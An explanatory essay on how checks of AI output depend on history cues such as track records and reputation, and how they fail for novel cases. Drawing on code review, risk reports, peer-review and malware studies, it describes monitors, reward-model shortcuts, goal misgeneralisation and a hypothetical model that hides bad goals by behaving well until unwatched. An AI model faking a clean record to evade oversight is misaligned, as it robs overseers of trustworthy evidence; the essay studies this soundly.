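# Oversight Signals That Are Missing in Novel Cases

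## Judging a case by its history and by its content

People who supervise AI systems have to decide whether something a system produced or did is acceptable. They can judge it by its content and by its history, which includes how the system behaved before, how similar requests turned out, and who built the system. A new case lacks some or all of this history. Researchers in fraud detection and recommendation systems call this the cold start problem, and philosophers had earlier studied a version of it when they asked how a layperson can tell which expert to believe.

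Meta's code review system uses both sorts of evidence. Its engineers use an AI agent, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to make routine code changes such as deleting unused code. The agent works from runbooks, which are stored instructions that each cover one type of change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company decides which changes may enter the codebase without a human reading them.

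A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it had no production incidents, few reverts (changes that engineers later undid), few rejections by human reviewers, and a minimum number of accepted changes. A machine-learned risk score then estimates how likely the particular change is to cause an incident. Finally, a language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as added tests, or risky ones, such as a logic error. The change goes through only if every edit falls into a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a human reviewer.

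This arrangement is a *check*, meaning any procedure, human or automatic, that decides whether an AI's output or action is acceptable. Each piece of evidence used in that decision is an *oversight signal*. The code supplies a *content cue*, a signal that the check reads from the case itself. The 60-day record is a *history cue*, a signal that exists only because the same or similar cases came before. Two cases can have the same content cues but different history cues. If two runbooks make identical changes to the code, Meta's system blocks the one with a history of reverts and lets the other proceed.

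History cues come in three kinds, and Meta uses all of them. A *track record* is the earlier performance of the same actor, model or item, like the runbook's 60 days. A *peer outcome* is how similar cases turned out, or how others judged this one. The risk score belongs mostly here, since a model can learn to predict incidents only from changes whose consequences somebody has already seen. *Reputation by association* is a verdict that the check borrows from the people, machines or sources behind a case. It appears in Meta's rules for code that humans write, where an engineer qualifies for automated review partly by belonging to an approved job family. (Someone outside those job families can get in with more than ten changes in the past year, which is a track record again, if a thin one.)

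Content and history overlap more than these definitions suggest. A language model's reading of a code change counts as a content cue because the text could be inspected even if nobody had ever proposed a change before, whereas a revert rate requires earlier changes. But the model learned to read code from earlier code, so it may misjudge a change unlike anything it learned from.

Adams and colleagues report that engineers revert changes reviewed by this system a third as often as other changes, and that production incidents follow them a fiftieth as often. The system only takes on changes that already look low-risk, so these figures can't show how much the checks reduce either rate.

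### History cues in the oversight of AI models

In *training*, developers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers so that its outputs come closer to examples or earn higher scores. In *deployment*, people use the resulting model. A *reward model* is a check used during training. Developers fit it to judgements about which outputs are better, then use its scores to train another AI, so they don't have to ask a person about every output. A *monitor* checks an AI in use by tracking its actions, its written reasoning or the activity inside its network, and can raise an alarm or block a step.

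Two numbers describe how well such a check works. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that it flags. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting of Meta's risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 changes in 10,000 cause incidents. That setting flags 1,000 changes, of which 6 are bad, so the true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is just under 10%.

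The three kinds of history cue apply directly to AI oversight. A model's track record is its past conduct in deployment. A monitor trained on requests that people labelled harmful or harmless relies on peer outcomes, because it classifies each new request by its resemblance to those. Reputation by association covers the standing of a website that an AI cites and of the family a model comes from.

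Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model named Claude Mythos Preview, makes a careful version of the argument from family. Anthropic believes that its earlier models could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals across heavy use, and nobody saw warning signs of such goals after release. It concludes that its process for making models probably tends to produce models without such goals, and Mythos Preview came out of much the same process. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on a later Anthropic risk report, lists a similar assumption in that report, namely that less capable earlier models behave similarly because the company trained them in similar ways.

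Human supervisors also rely partly on history, without writing it down as a rule. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people tire of these requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. This may be partly because they get better at judging which tasks suit the agent, but presumably also because they rely on an uneventful past instead of looking at the present command. History is quick to consult and usually a reliable guide, which largely explains why checks rely on it.

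### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked through a close relative of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field solid enough to settle the matter. A supervisor who can't fully follow an AI's work is in a similar position. Goldman listed five places where the layperson might find a reason to believe one expert over the other:

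- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

Track records are the only cue on the list that is obviously about history, but almost all the others also depend on the past. A credential exists because someone examined the expert earlier, and it is about as trustworthy as the examiners. Agreement requires that other people have already considered the question.

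Agreement also has to be independent to be worth anything. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write X(H) for "X believes hypothesis H". The strength of X's belief as evidence is a likelihood ratio, the probability of X(H) if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. When Y agrees with X, the ratio becomes

[P(X(H) | H) × P(Y(H) | X(H), H)] ÷ [P(X(H) | not H) × P(Y(H) | X(H), not H)]

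If Y follows X blindly, both terms for Y equal 1 and the ratio is the same as for X alone. For example, suppose X believes H with probability 0.8 when H is true and 0.2 when it is false, which gives a ratio of 4. An equally reliable and fully independent Y raises the ratio to 16, but adding one blind follower, or a thousand, leaves it at 4. The ratio also stays at 4 if Y follows X only some of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether H is true or false. Several copies of one language model that all approve the same change are probably closer to followers than to independent experts.

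A layperson can often find out about an expert's interests, such as who pays them, without knowing how accurate that expert has been. But the reason to care about payment comes from earlier cases. Friedberg and colleagues (1999), whom Goldman cites, compared published studies of new cancer drugs and found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

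The remaining source, arguments, is the only one on the list that is plainly a content cue. In what Goldman calls direct justification, the layperson accepts an argument's premises and sees that they support the conclusion, which doesn't depend on anyone's past. But laypeople usually can't assess the premises, so Goldman adds an indirect route in which the layperson watches the debate, notices that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, and infers that the first side knows more. This also works on day one, but Goldman calls it a very delicate matter, since well-coached witnesses and skilled debaters can look better informed than they are.

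Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best source of evidence about expertise. He argues that people ignorant of a field can sometimes tell whether past answers in it were right, because a statement they can't check at one time may be easy to check later. Ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A person who keeps getting such things right very likely has some real expertise. If proven experts train others, it is plausible that the trainees have comparable competence. Anthropic's argument from its model family has the same structure and the same weakness, since both arguments depend on how faithfully training passes on good qualities.

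None of this helps when there is no track record or no way to consult it. Goldman gives the example of a juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. *Evaluating expertise*, an essay on the same question, describes the alternative in engineers' terms. A black-box assessment is based only on an expert's past accuracy, whereas a clear-box assessment is based on how the expert reaches conclusions, so it can begin before any record exists. For a wholly new question, roughly two items on Goldman's list remain: arguments, which the layperson is badly placed to judge, and interests, which don't help much when both sides have them.

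### Cues that are absent, late, stale or fake

People say "there is no history" about several different situations, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the cue never existed. A runbook that an engineer wrote this morning, for example, has no revert rate. An empty record can be mistaken for a clean one, since zero changes also means zero incidents. Meta's minimum number of accepted changes guards against this, but it has to be fairly high to be useful. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten changes without an incident are still compatible with a true incident rate of 26%, and it takes about 300 incident-free changes to rule out a rate above 1%.

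Sometimes the cue comes late. A fault in yesterday's change may not surface until next month. When the decision is made, a late cue looks just like one that will never come, but it leaves more options, such as waiting or taking a reversible action. Meta's system holds the agent's approved changes for a set delay during which a human can still reject them, though the delay mainly gives a person time to look rather than time for consequences to appear.

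A cue can also remain available after it stops being informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A stronger model still gets a score on such a test, but the score no longer distinguishes it from a weaker one.

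Someone may also have faked the cue, and with AI that could be the system being judged. In its *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic considers a model with bad goals that cannot risk getting caught, and so does nothing wrong, or nothing that anyone notices, for many months after release. The absence of trouble would then be poor evidence of good goals. Anthropic finds this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, because it thinks models of that ability would have slipped up at some point.

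Stale and fake cues are arguably worse than absent ones, because the record looks complete and nothing prompts a closer look. Ordinary records have milder faults. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers at Meta fix some faults without recording an incident, revert some changes only as a precaution, and can't always tell which of several changes caused a failure when they landed close together.

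### The reference class problem and degrees of novelty

Whether a case has a history depends on how one describes it. Suppose a runbook written this week deletes unused code from a payment service. The change has no precedent if it is described as this runbook's work. It has thousands of precedents if it is described as a deletion of unused code, and engineers reverted, say, 1 in 1,000 of those. It has a few hundred if it is described as a change to the payment service, and engineers reverted 1 in 50 of those. All three descriptions are true, but they support very different estimates of the risk.

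To estimate a probability for a single case, one has to group it with others. The case belongs to many groups, often with no single group containing the others, and the frequencies differ between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) gives a modern treatment. Narrowing the group doesn't solve the problem, because only the case itself matches in every respect. A wider group provides more data, but its cases may differ in the very respect that matters.

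In practice, someone has to stipulate when a new case can be judged by an older one's history. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) focuses on evidence about one model, Claude Opus 4, and sets out conditions under which the same analysis would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, so for this purpose it could be judged by Opus 4's history even though it was a new model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet them.

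Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, build this relativity into the definition. They start from the situations that an agent has met up to now, E, a measure D of how dissimilar two situations are for the purposes of a given task, and a threshold δ. Roughly, a situation w is novel when

D(w, w′) > δ for every earlier situation w′ in E

Whether a situation is novel can depend on the task, the measure and the threshold. Boult and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard toy problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it. A near-optimal controller did just as well after reasonable changes to the strength of gravity, even though it still assumed the old value, so some novelty is harmless. Gravity is also not one of the four quantities the controller observes, so a situation can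 be new in a way that no single observation reveals.

Whether a case is novel also depends on whose history it is compared with. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) separates novelty relative to one agent's experience from novelty relative to the history of the environment. Under the agent-based definition, two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. In oversight, a model may be entirely new to one company's monitor even though it has a year of good conduct at another company.

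A *novel case*, then, is one for which one or more history cues do not exist under the description that the check uses, and novelty comes in degrees. The software agent shows how much survives at each:

| What is new | Example | Track record | Peer outcomes | Reputation by association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item | A familiar agent submits one more change of a familiar type | Available for the agent | Available | Available |
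| The actor | A new agent makes a familiar type of change | None | Available | Perhaps, from its developer or model family |
| The kind of task | A familiar agent starts on work that no agent has done before | Available, but from other work | None | Available, but from other work |

Almost every case is a new item, but checks mostly still work because everything around the item is familiar. In one respect, a new kind of task is more misleading than a new actor, because the agent still has a record that looks as reliable as ever but may have little bearing on the task. These degrees of novelty can also combine. When a newly released model takes on work that no earlier model could do, it has neither a track record nor peers, and the only history cue left is the standing of its model family, which Anthropic gave less weight for Mythos Preview.

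## How a check comes to depend on history, and what it does without it

When a case has no history, a check must rely on whatever content cues remain. It often uses them badly, even when they are good, because its developers fitted it to cases where history was available and content hardly mattered.

### A worked example

Suppose a check estimates the quality of a code change, y, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across changes. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The check uses two cues. The history cue, h, comes from the record of the agent that wrote the change, and equals y plus random noise with a variance of 0.1. The content cue, c, comes from reading the code, and equals y plus random noise with a variance of 1. The two noises are independent of each other and of y. The history cue is much more accurate than the content cue, as may well be the case for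 a familiar agent doing familiar work.

The check's estimate is a·h + b·c, and its developers choose the weights a and b that minimise the mean squared error over past cases. The estimate misses y by (1 − a − b)·y, less a times the noise in h and b times the noise in c. These three parts are independent, so their variances add up:

error = (1 − a − b)² + 0.1a² + b²

The error is smallest where its slopes in a and b are both zero. Setting the slope in a to zero gives a = 10(1 − a − b), and setting the slope in b to zero gives b = 1 − a − b. So a = 10b. Substituting this into the second equation gives b = 1 − 11b, so the best weights are 10/12 on history and 1/12 on content. The error is then (1 + 10 + 1)/144, or about 0.083, compared with 1 for guessing 0 for every change.

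Now suppose a new agent with no record submits a change. The software stores the missing record as 0, which is also the average in this example. If nobody adjusts the weights, the estimate is c/12. This differs from y by 11/12 of y minus 1/12 of the noise in c, so the error is (121 + 1)/144, or 0.847. That is only slightly better than guessing, even though the content cue is as accurate as before.

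A check fitted to content alone would do better. Its error is (1 − b)² + b², where b is the weight on the content cue. This error is smallest at b = 1/2, where it equals 0.5.

The rise from 0.083 to 0.847 therefore has two parts. The *unavoidable loss* is 0.5 − 0.083 = 0.417, the accuracy lost because the record carried information that nothing else supplies. The *avoidable loss* is 0.847 − 0.5 = 0.347, the further accuracy lost because the check learned to give the content cue only a sixth of the weight it should have. DropoutNet, a paper on recommendation systems, reports the same effect in practice. The avoidable loss also grows as the record gets more accurate. With a noiseless record, the best weight on content is zero, so the check can only guess when the record is missing.

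Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, proved that a linear predictor that loses one of its cues can do arbitrarily worse than guessing the average. The following example is one case of their construction, with the cues renamed. Suppose that strong agents get the difficult changes, so a simple change usually comes from an agent with a poor record. Let the record r have variance 1, let simplicity be s = −3r plus noise of variance 1, and let quality be 3r + s plus noise of variance 1. With both cues, the best weights are 3 on the record and 1 on simplicity. Without the record, the weight on simplicity should drop to 0.1, because simplicity now mostly indicates a weak agent. If the check keeps the weight at 1, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 2 for guessing the average.

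In a study of film ratings, most of the loss was avoidable, unlike in the worked example. Menon and Elkan (2018), in *Dyadic Prediction Using a Latent Feature Log-Linear Model*, predicted how many stars users would give to films. Their basic model learned only from past ratings, and for new users or films they used averages of its predictions. Its average error was 0.716 stars for known users and films, 0.804 for new users, and 0.961 when both user and film were new. Adding the user's age, gender and occupation and the film's genre lowered these errors to 0.706, 0.712 and 0.745. So the basic model's error was about 0.25 stars higher in wholly new cases than in familiar ones, and adding these very crude cues cut the error in wholly new cases by about 0.22 stars.

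Developers can reduce the avoidable loss by hiding the history cue at random while fitting the check. If they hide it in half of the cases, the best weights in the worked example become 10/17 on history and 6/17 on content. The error on new cases falls from 0.847 to 0.543, close to the floor of 0.5, but the error on familiar cases nearly doubles, from 0.083 to 0.163. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) tests this idea on images of handwritten digits, in a scenario called "nightmare at test time", where inputs present in training are missing in use. Classifiers trained with random deletions performed better than the alternatives, especially when more than half of the inputs were missing.

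The check does worse on familiar cases because it has to use the same pair of weights for familiar and novel cases. A check that can distinguish a blank from a real value could use a separate pair for each, and would then reach 0.083 and 0.5. Whether it can distinguish them depends on what the software writes into the empty field.

### What goes into the empty field

To see the effect on approvals, suppose that quality averages 2 instead of 0, and that the check approves any change with an estimated quality of at least 1. With both cues, the best estimate is (2 + 10h + c)/12, where the 2 is the population average. The check then approves about 85% of changes, and 84% of all changes have a true quality of at least 1. The table shows what happens to new agents whose work is as good as everyone else's when only the value filled in for their missing history changes.

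| Value written in place of the record | Content cue needed for approval | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 or more | Almost none |
| The population average, 2 | −10 or more | Almost all |
| The record one would predict from the content | 0 or more | 92% |

Almost every content cue falls between −3 and 7, so in the first two rows the filling determines the verdict regardless of the code. A supervisor who looked only at approval rates might mistake the first check for a strict one and the second for a lenient one.

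When a value is missing, a check usually defaults to zero, and often it can't distinguish that zero from a real value. Zhou and colleagues found that a healthcare provider's records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, when 75.7% to 90.3% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many of the others had presumably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or another site that didn't report to the provider. A model reading those records would treat them as unvaccinated. A default of zero counts against a case if the field is a quality score, and in its favor if the field is a count of incidents.

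When there are many fields, the number left blank starts to affect the output. In *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) varied how many of one patient's examinations they gave to a neural network that predicted deaths in hospital. The predicted probability of death rose with the number of examinations, regardless of the results. To counter this, they scaled up the remaining inputs in proportion to how many were missing. In a separate test on diabetes, this raised from 0.912 to 0.928 the chance that the model ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

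**The population average** is reasonable if new cases are typical. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) shows that, for a linear model with a single cue, filling in the average is optimal when values go missing purely at random. When the highest values go missing, the right value to fill in is the average of those high values. New agents are rarely a random sample of all agents, so the overall average will often be wrong for them.

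**The average of recent newcomers** is meant to correct for this. Tran and Xie used it in a competition to predict which pairs of scientific concepts would next appear together in a paper, described in *Improving random walk rankings with feature selection and imputation* (2021). More than a third of the test pairs included a concept absent from the training data. Tran and Xie gave each absent concept the average features of concepts that had appeared recently, and added some pairs filled in this way to the training data. Training on these pairs raised their models' scores on the same ranking measure by about 0.02. They finished second, 0.01 behind the winner.

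The practice matters because filling the empty field with a better value doesn't by itself restore the proper weight on content. If recent newcomers in the code example turned out to average 0.8, and that value were used, the check would require a content cue of at least 2. About 20% of these newcomers would reach it, although 42% deserve approval. A check refitted to newcomers would require a cue of only 1.2 and approve 39%.

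**A value borrowed from neighbours** is the record of a similar agent, such as an earlier model from the same developer. If the true qualities of the two agents have a correlation of ρ, the error in the worked example with unchanged weights is (232 − 220ρ)/144. Borrowing is more accurate than using the population average only if ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.9 the error is 0.236, much lower than content alone can achieve. At ρ = 0 it is 1.61, well above the error from guessing, because the check still puts 10/12 of its weight on an unrelated agent's record. Anthropic's argument from its model family assumes that this correlation is high.

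**A value predicted from the content** is less common in practice but does best in the table. In the worked example, the expected record given the content cue c is c/2. Putting that into the original formula gives (10/12)(c/2) + c/12 = c/2, the same estimate as a check fitted to content alone. This removes the avoidable loss without refitting. The match is exact because everything in the example is linear. For curved relationships, *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) shows that a small error remains if one fills in expected values and leaves the original rule unchanged.

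The same paper proves that almost any filling rule can be optimal, provided that a flexible enough model then trains on filled-in cases. This fits what Yi and colleagues measured. In their diabetes test, networks trained on data filled with zeros, averages or neighbours' values scored 0.912, 0.912 and 0.911. The drastic differences in the table above come from a formula that never met a blank while its developers were fitting it. (In practice the choice still matters somewhat, because some fillings leave the model a harder rule to learn.)

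Labeling a missing history "unknown" seems the most honest option. Zhou and colleagues showed that if a flag marks each missing value, and values go missing at random or for reasons visible in the other cues, then the best rule is the same in training and in use. But the check has to learn that rule from flagged cases. If every training case had a history, the raised flag is another input the check was not trained on.

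Labelling an answer's source "unknown" can make a language model judge it less favourably. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers and attached invented labels about who had written each. When they swapped the labels and left the answers alone, the models favoured experts over humans, humans over language models, and all of these over an unknown source. The models' written reasons mentioned the source in at most 2% of cases, so reading them would not reveal the preference. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper, reports the size of the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" on factual answers changed how often it picked the first answer by 18 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points on factual answers and 14 on creative writing. Both papers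 tested models that are now old, and current ones may behave differently, but a developer who writes "source unknown" into a prompt should probably test how it affects the verdicts.

A check can also return "unknown", in which case a person has to decide. This avoids an arbitrary approval or refusal, as long as there are enough people to review these cases and their judgement doesn't depend on the same missing record.

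### When the history cue misleads

The worked example assumes that the record is accurate. People also give weight to records that contain little information about the case they are judging, and an experiment on scientific peer review suggests how much weight they give them.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper written by two members of their team. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. They worked at the same institute, so their affiliation did not distinguish them. The paper wasn't online, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* sent 3,299 invitations to review it and received 534 reports.

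There were five versions of the procedure. In three of them the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. These three give the cleanest comparison, because the name couldn't influence who agreed to review:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laureate | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
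| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| The novice | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

In the other two versions, the invitation carried one of the names. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua, and 30.7% when it named nobody. Those who agreed despite seeing Inoua's name reviewed more leniently, which partly offset the disadvantage. A history cue can thus affect who does the checking as well as what they conclude.

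The text was the same in every arm, so its quality can't explain the 43-point gap in rejections. If laureates write better papers on average, the name is legitimate evidence and may justify some of the difference. But reviewers also rated the figures and tables as more appropriate when Smith's name was on the manuscript, even though they could see them for themselves. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything else about them.

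The verdicts in at least one of the two named arms must therefore be some distance from what the paper deserved, and removing the name would bring them closer. The experiment can't show which arm that is, because nobody knows how good the paper really was, and the anonymous 48% isn't a correct answer to measure the others against.

The worked example shows how noisy a history cue must be before it is better to drop it. The noise in the record had a variance of 0.1 when the developers fitted the check, and now has a variance of v. With the old weights, the check's error is (2 + 100v)/144. Once v exceeds 0.7, a check fitted to content alone does better. Above 1.2, blanking the record reduces the error even if nobody adjusts the weights. The record can therefore become much noisier before the check would do better without it, but a record that is faked or comes from a different kind of work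 could easily pass that point.

Other experiments on reviewers have found smaller effects. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varying the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either mattered. A famous person is a stronger cue than a well-regarded university, which may explain part of the difference. However, *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the research, describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to favour famous authors, top universities and top companies. It concludes that such biases depend heavily on context, so the size of the effect in Huber's experiment shouldn't be generalized to other settings.

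AI reviewers show a version of it too. For *Prestige over merit* (2025), Howell, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ten published papers with invented author names and four real universities attached, and collected 402,500 responses. Papers attributed to less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. Showing any author reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. On average, the model treated papers with no named author worse than papers with one, whereas Huber's human reviewers placed the anonymous version between the laureate's and the novice's.

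Howell and colleagues also found that removing the name doesn't always remove the history. GPT-4o-mini could tell from the text who wrote six of the ten papers, because earlier versions and press coverage had been in its training data. The researchers had to rewrite titles and abstracts until it no longer could. A developer who wants to know how a check performs without history needs to run a similar test, because what looks like a response to content may still depend on history.

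### What an AI learns from verdicts that rested on history

Developers also use a check's verdicts to train other AI systems, which can then pick up the check's dependence on history. Suppose a coding agent trains on approvals from a check that mostly looked at whether similar changes had gone well. The aims "write good code" and "write code like the code that passed before" earn the same approvals on familiar tasks, so the training data can't determine whether the agent learns one, the other or a mixture. The two aims lead to different behaviour only on a new kind of task. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an AI learns an unintended aim in this way.

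The idea comes from two older, closely related lines of research, on shortcut learning and underspecification. *Shortcut learning*, a term that Geirhos and colleagues popularized in 2020, means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the intended task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already considered cancerous, so the ink was a history cue within the image, and the network was partly relying on their earlier judgment. In use, the network would help make that judgment, before any ink had been drawn.

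In that case the best possible score on the training data requires using the ink, just as the best weights in the worked example favour the record. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in *underspecification*, where several solutions do equally well in training and testing but differ in use. Suppose that both cues in the worked example equal y exactly. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give an error of zero. If the weight on history is w, the error on a case with no history is w², which can be anything from 0 to 1, and no test on familiar cases can reveal it. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real systems for images, language and medical records. Models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training got equivalent test scores but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them.

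Later work has looked at which solution training tends to produce. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear neural networks mathematically and found that they are biased towards the feature that dominates most of the training data. That feature still has a large influence on the output after training, and experiments with more complex networks suggested the same. If most training cases are familiar, this bias would favour history cues even where content would work equally well, though Lim and colleagues didn't test history cues specifically.

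Randomness between training runs also makes it harder to compare two checks, because a check that does well on new cases in one run might not in the next. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to show that randomness between runs raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem in reward models to limited human preference data, which can't separate the true standard from wrong ones that fit equally well. Known shortcuts include judging an answer by its length, formatting or confident tone. *DynaCF* (2026) adds that such biases can grow when the reward model trains another AI, because training pushes that AI towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

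Two experiments from 2026 show directly how much training examples leave undetermined. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on identical conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations were consistent with both values, the earlier documents determined which one each copy applied to other topics.

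Developers could state the intended reason before they show any examples, but Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that this remedy breaks easily. Their models first read documents that favoured either a charter of rules or profit. They then saw 8,192 examples of choosing which ship to send on a trading run, all compatible with both motives. On new cases where the motives conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where profit won, the figure fell to 13%. In ordinary conversation the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking the model about its rules would not have revealed the change.

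The ships are a toy setting, and the examples are demonstrations rather than a check's verdicts. If the result carries over, however, a few verdicts in which a good record excused bad work could have a disproportionately large effect. The same experiments included two charter rules that the models read about but never saw in the later examples. Reading about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, which is an improvement but not enough to rely on.

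How far a trained behaviour spreads is at least partly predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines models that became malicious on other topics after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. In all twelve settings tested, the malicious behaviour was weaker on prompts further from the training prompts. This distance was measured using the original model's internal activity, so developers could measure it before training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines 66 values that developers try to instil and how training on one changes behaviour on the others. Predictions based on a model's internal activity while it applied a value were significantly better than predictions based on written descriptions of the values. A supervisor who judges by description that a new task is close to familiar ones may therefore misjudge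 how well the training will carry over.

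## Fraud and malware detection when the history is short

Security companies and online shops judge millions of files, sellers and payments, and for some of these they later find out whether the judgment was right. This lets them measure, on real cases, how much a missing history weakens their checks. The checks rely heavily on history, and the people trying to get past them know it.

### Judging a file by the machines that hold it

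Antivirus programs traditionally searched files for signatures, which are patterns from malicious software (malware) that analysts had already found. Attackers responded by altering the program slightly for each victim. Symantec, a security company, then built a system called Polonium that ignores a file's code and looks at which computers have the file. Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, in *Polonium*, describe a version that used reports from 48 million volunteers' computers about 903 million program files. The system links each computer to every file on it, which makes 37 billion links, and estimates the probability that each file is good:

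1. **Priors.** Every file and computer gets a starting estimate. Files that analysts know to be good start at 0.99 and files they know to be bad start at 0.01. An unknown file starts higher the more computers have it, because good programs tend to spread widely. A computer's starting estimate comes from a reputation score, which Symantec calculates from the computer's use with an unpublished formula.
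2. **Messages.** Each computer passes a small adjustment to each of its files. The adjustment is upwards if the computer probably has a good reputation and downwards if it probably doesn't.
3. **Updating.** Polonium combines a file's prior with all the adjustments it received. It then feeds the new file estimates into the formula for the computers' reputations, and the next round begins.
4. **Threshold.** Files below a cut-off count as malware. Chau and colleagues chose the cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of good files, and stopped when further rounds no longer caught more malware at that rate.

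Each adjustment is very weak. If a computer is good with probability p, its message multiplies the odds that the file is good by

[0.5 + 0.001 × (2p − 1)] ÷ [0.5 − 0.001 × (2p − 1)]

For p = 0.9, each computer multiplies the odds by 1.0032. A file that starts at 50% moves to 50.08% if it is on one such computer and to about 96% if it is on a thousand. So the verdict on a rare file stays close to the prior.

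Chau and colleagues tested Polonium on files whose true status they knew but had withheld from the system. The table gives the share of malware it caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Computers that have the file | After one round | After seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 48% | Not reported |
| 4 or more | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| 8 or more | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| 16 or more | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| 32 or more | 92.1% | 93.9% |
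| 256 or more | 89.8% | 92.5% |

Chau and colleagues considered 48% too low to be usable. When a verdict is based on only two or three computers, slightly wrong information about one of them can change it. More history brings little improvement beyond about 16 computers.

The table leaves out most files. About 850 million of the 903 million, or 94%, had each appeared on only one computer. Chau and colleagues suggested that Polonium should return "unknown" for any file on fewer than about five computers, leaving Symantec's other methods to classify it. Combining the methods this way seems to have worked. When Symantec's analysts labelled a sample of files that users were encountering, they found that Polonium raised the detection rate of the existing methods by 10 percentage points.

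Microsoft's TITAN, which Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, spreads reputation in a similar way among files, internet addresses, email senders and other items. It scores each item from 0 for harmless to 1 for malicious, and an item without a clear reputation starts near 0.5. On average, 39% of items start out unknown. Links between items also expire. In the published settings, a link to an internet address lasts 12 hours and a link to a file lasts a week.

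### Files that exist on only one machine

A later study, *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017), covers files that Polonium could not judge. It points out that the first copy of a malicious file is the hardest to label, because there are no other copies to provide context. Most malware files only ever appear on one machine, so waiting for a history doesn't help with most malware.

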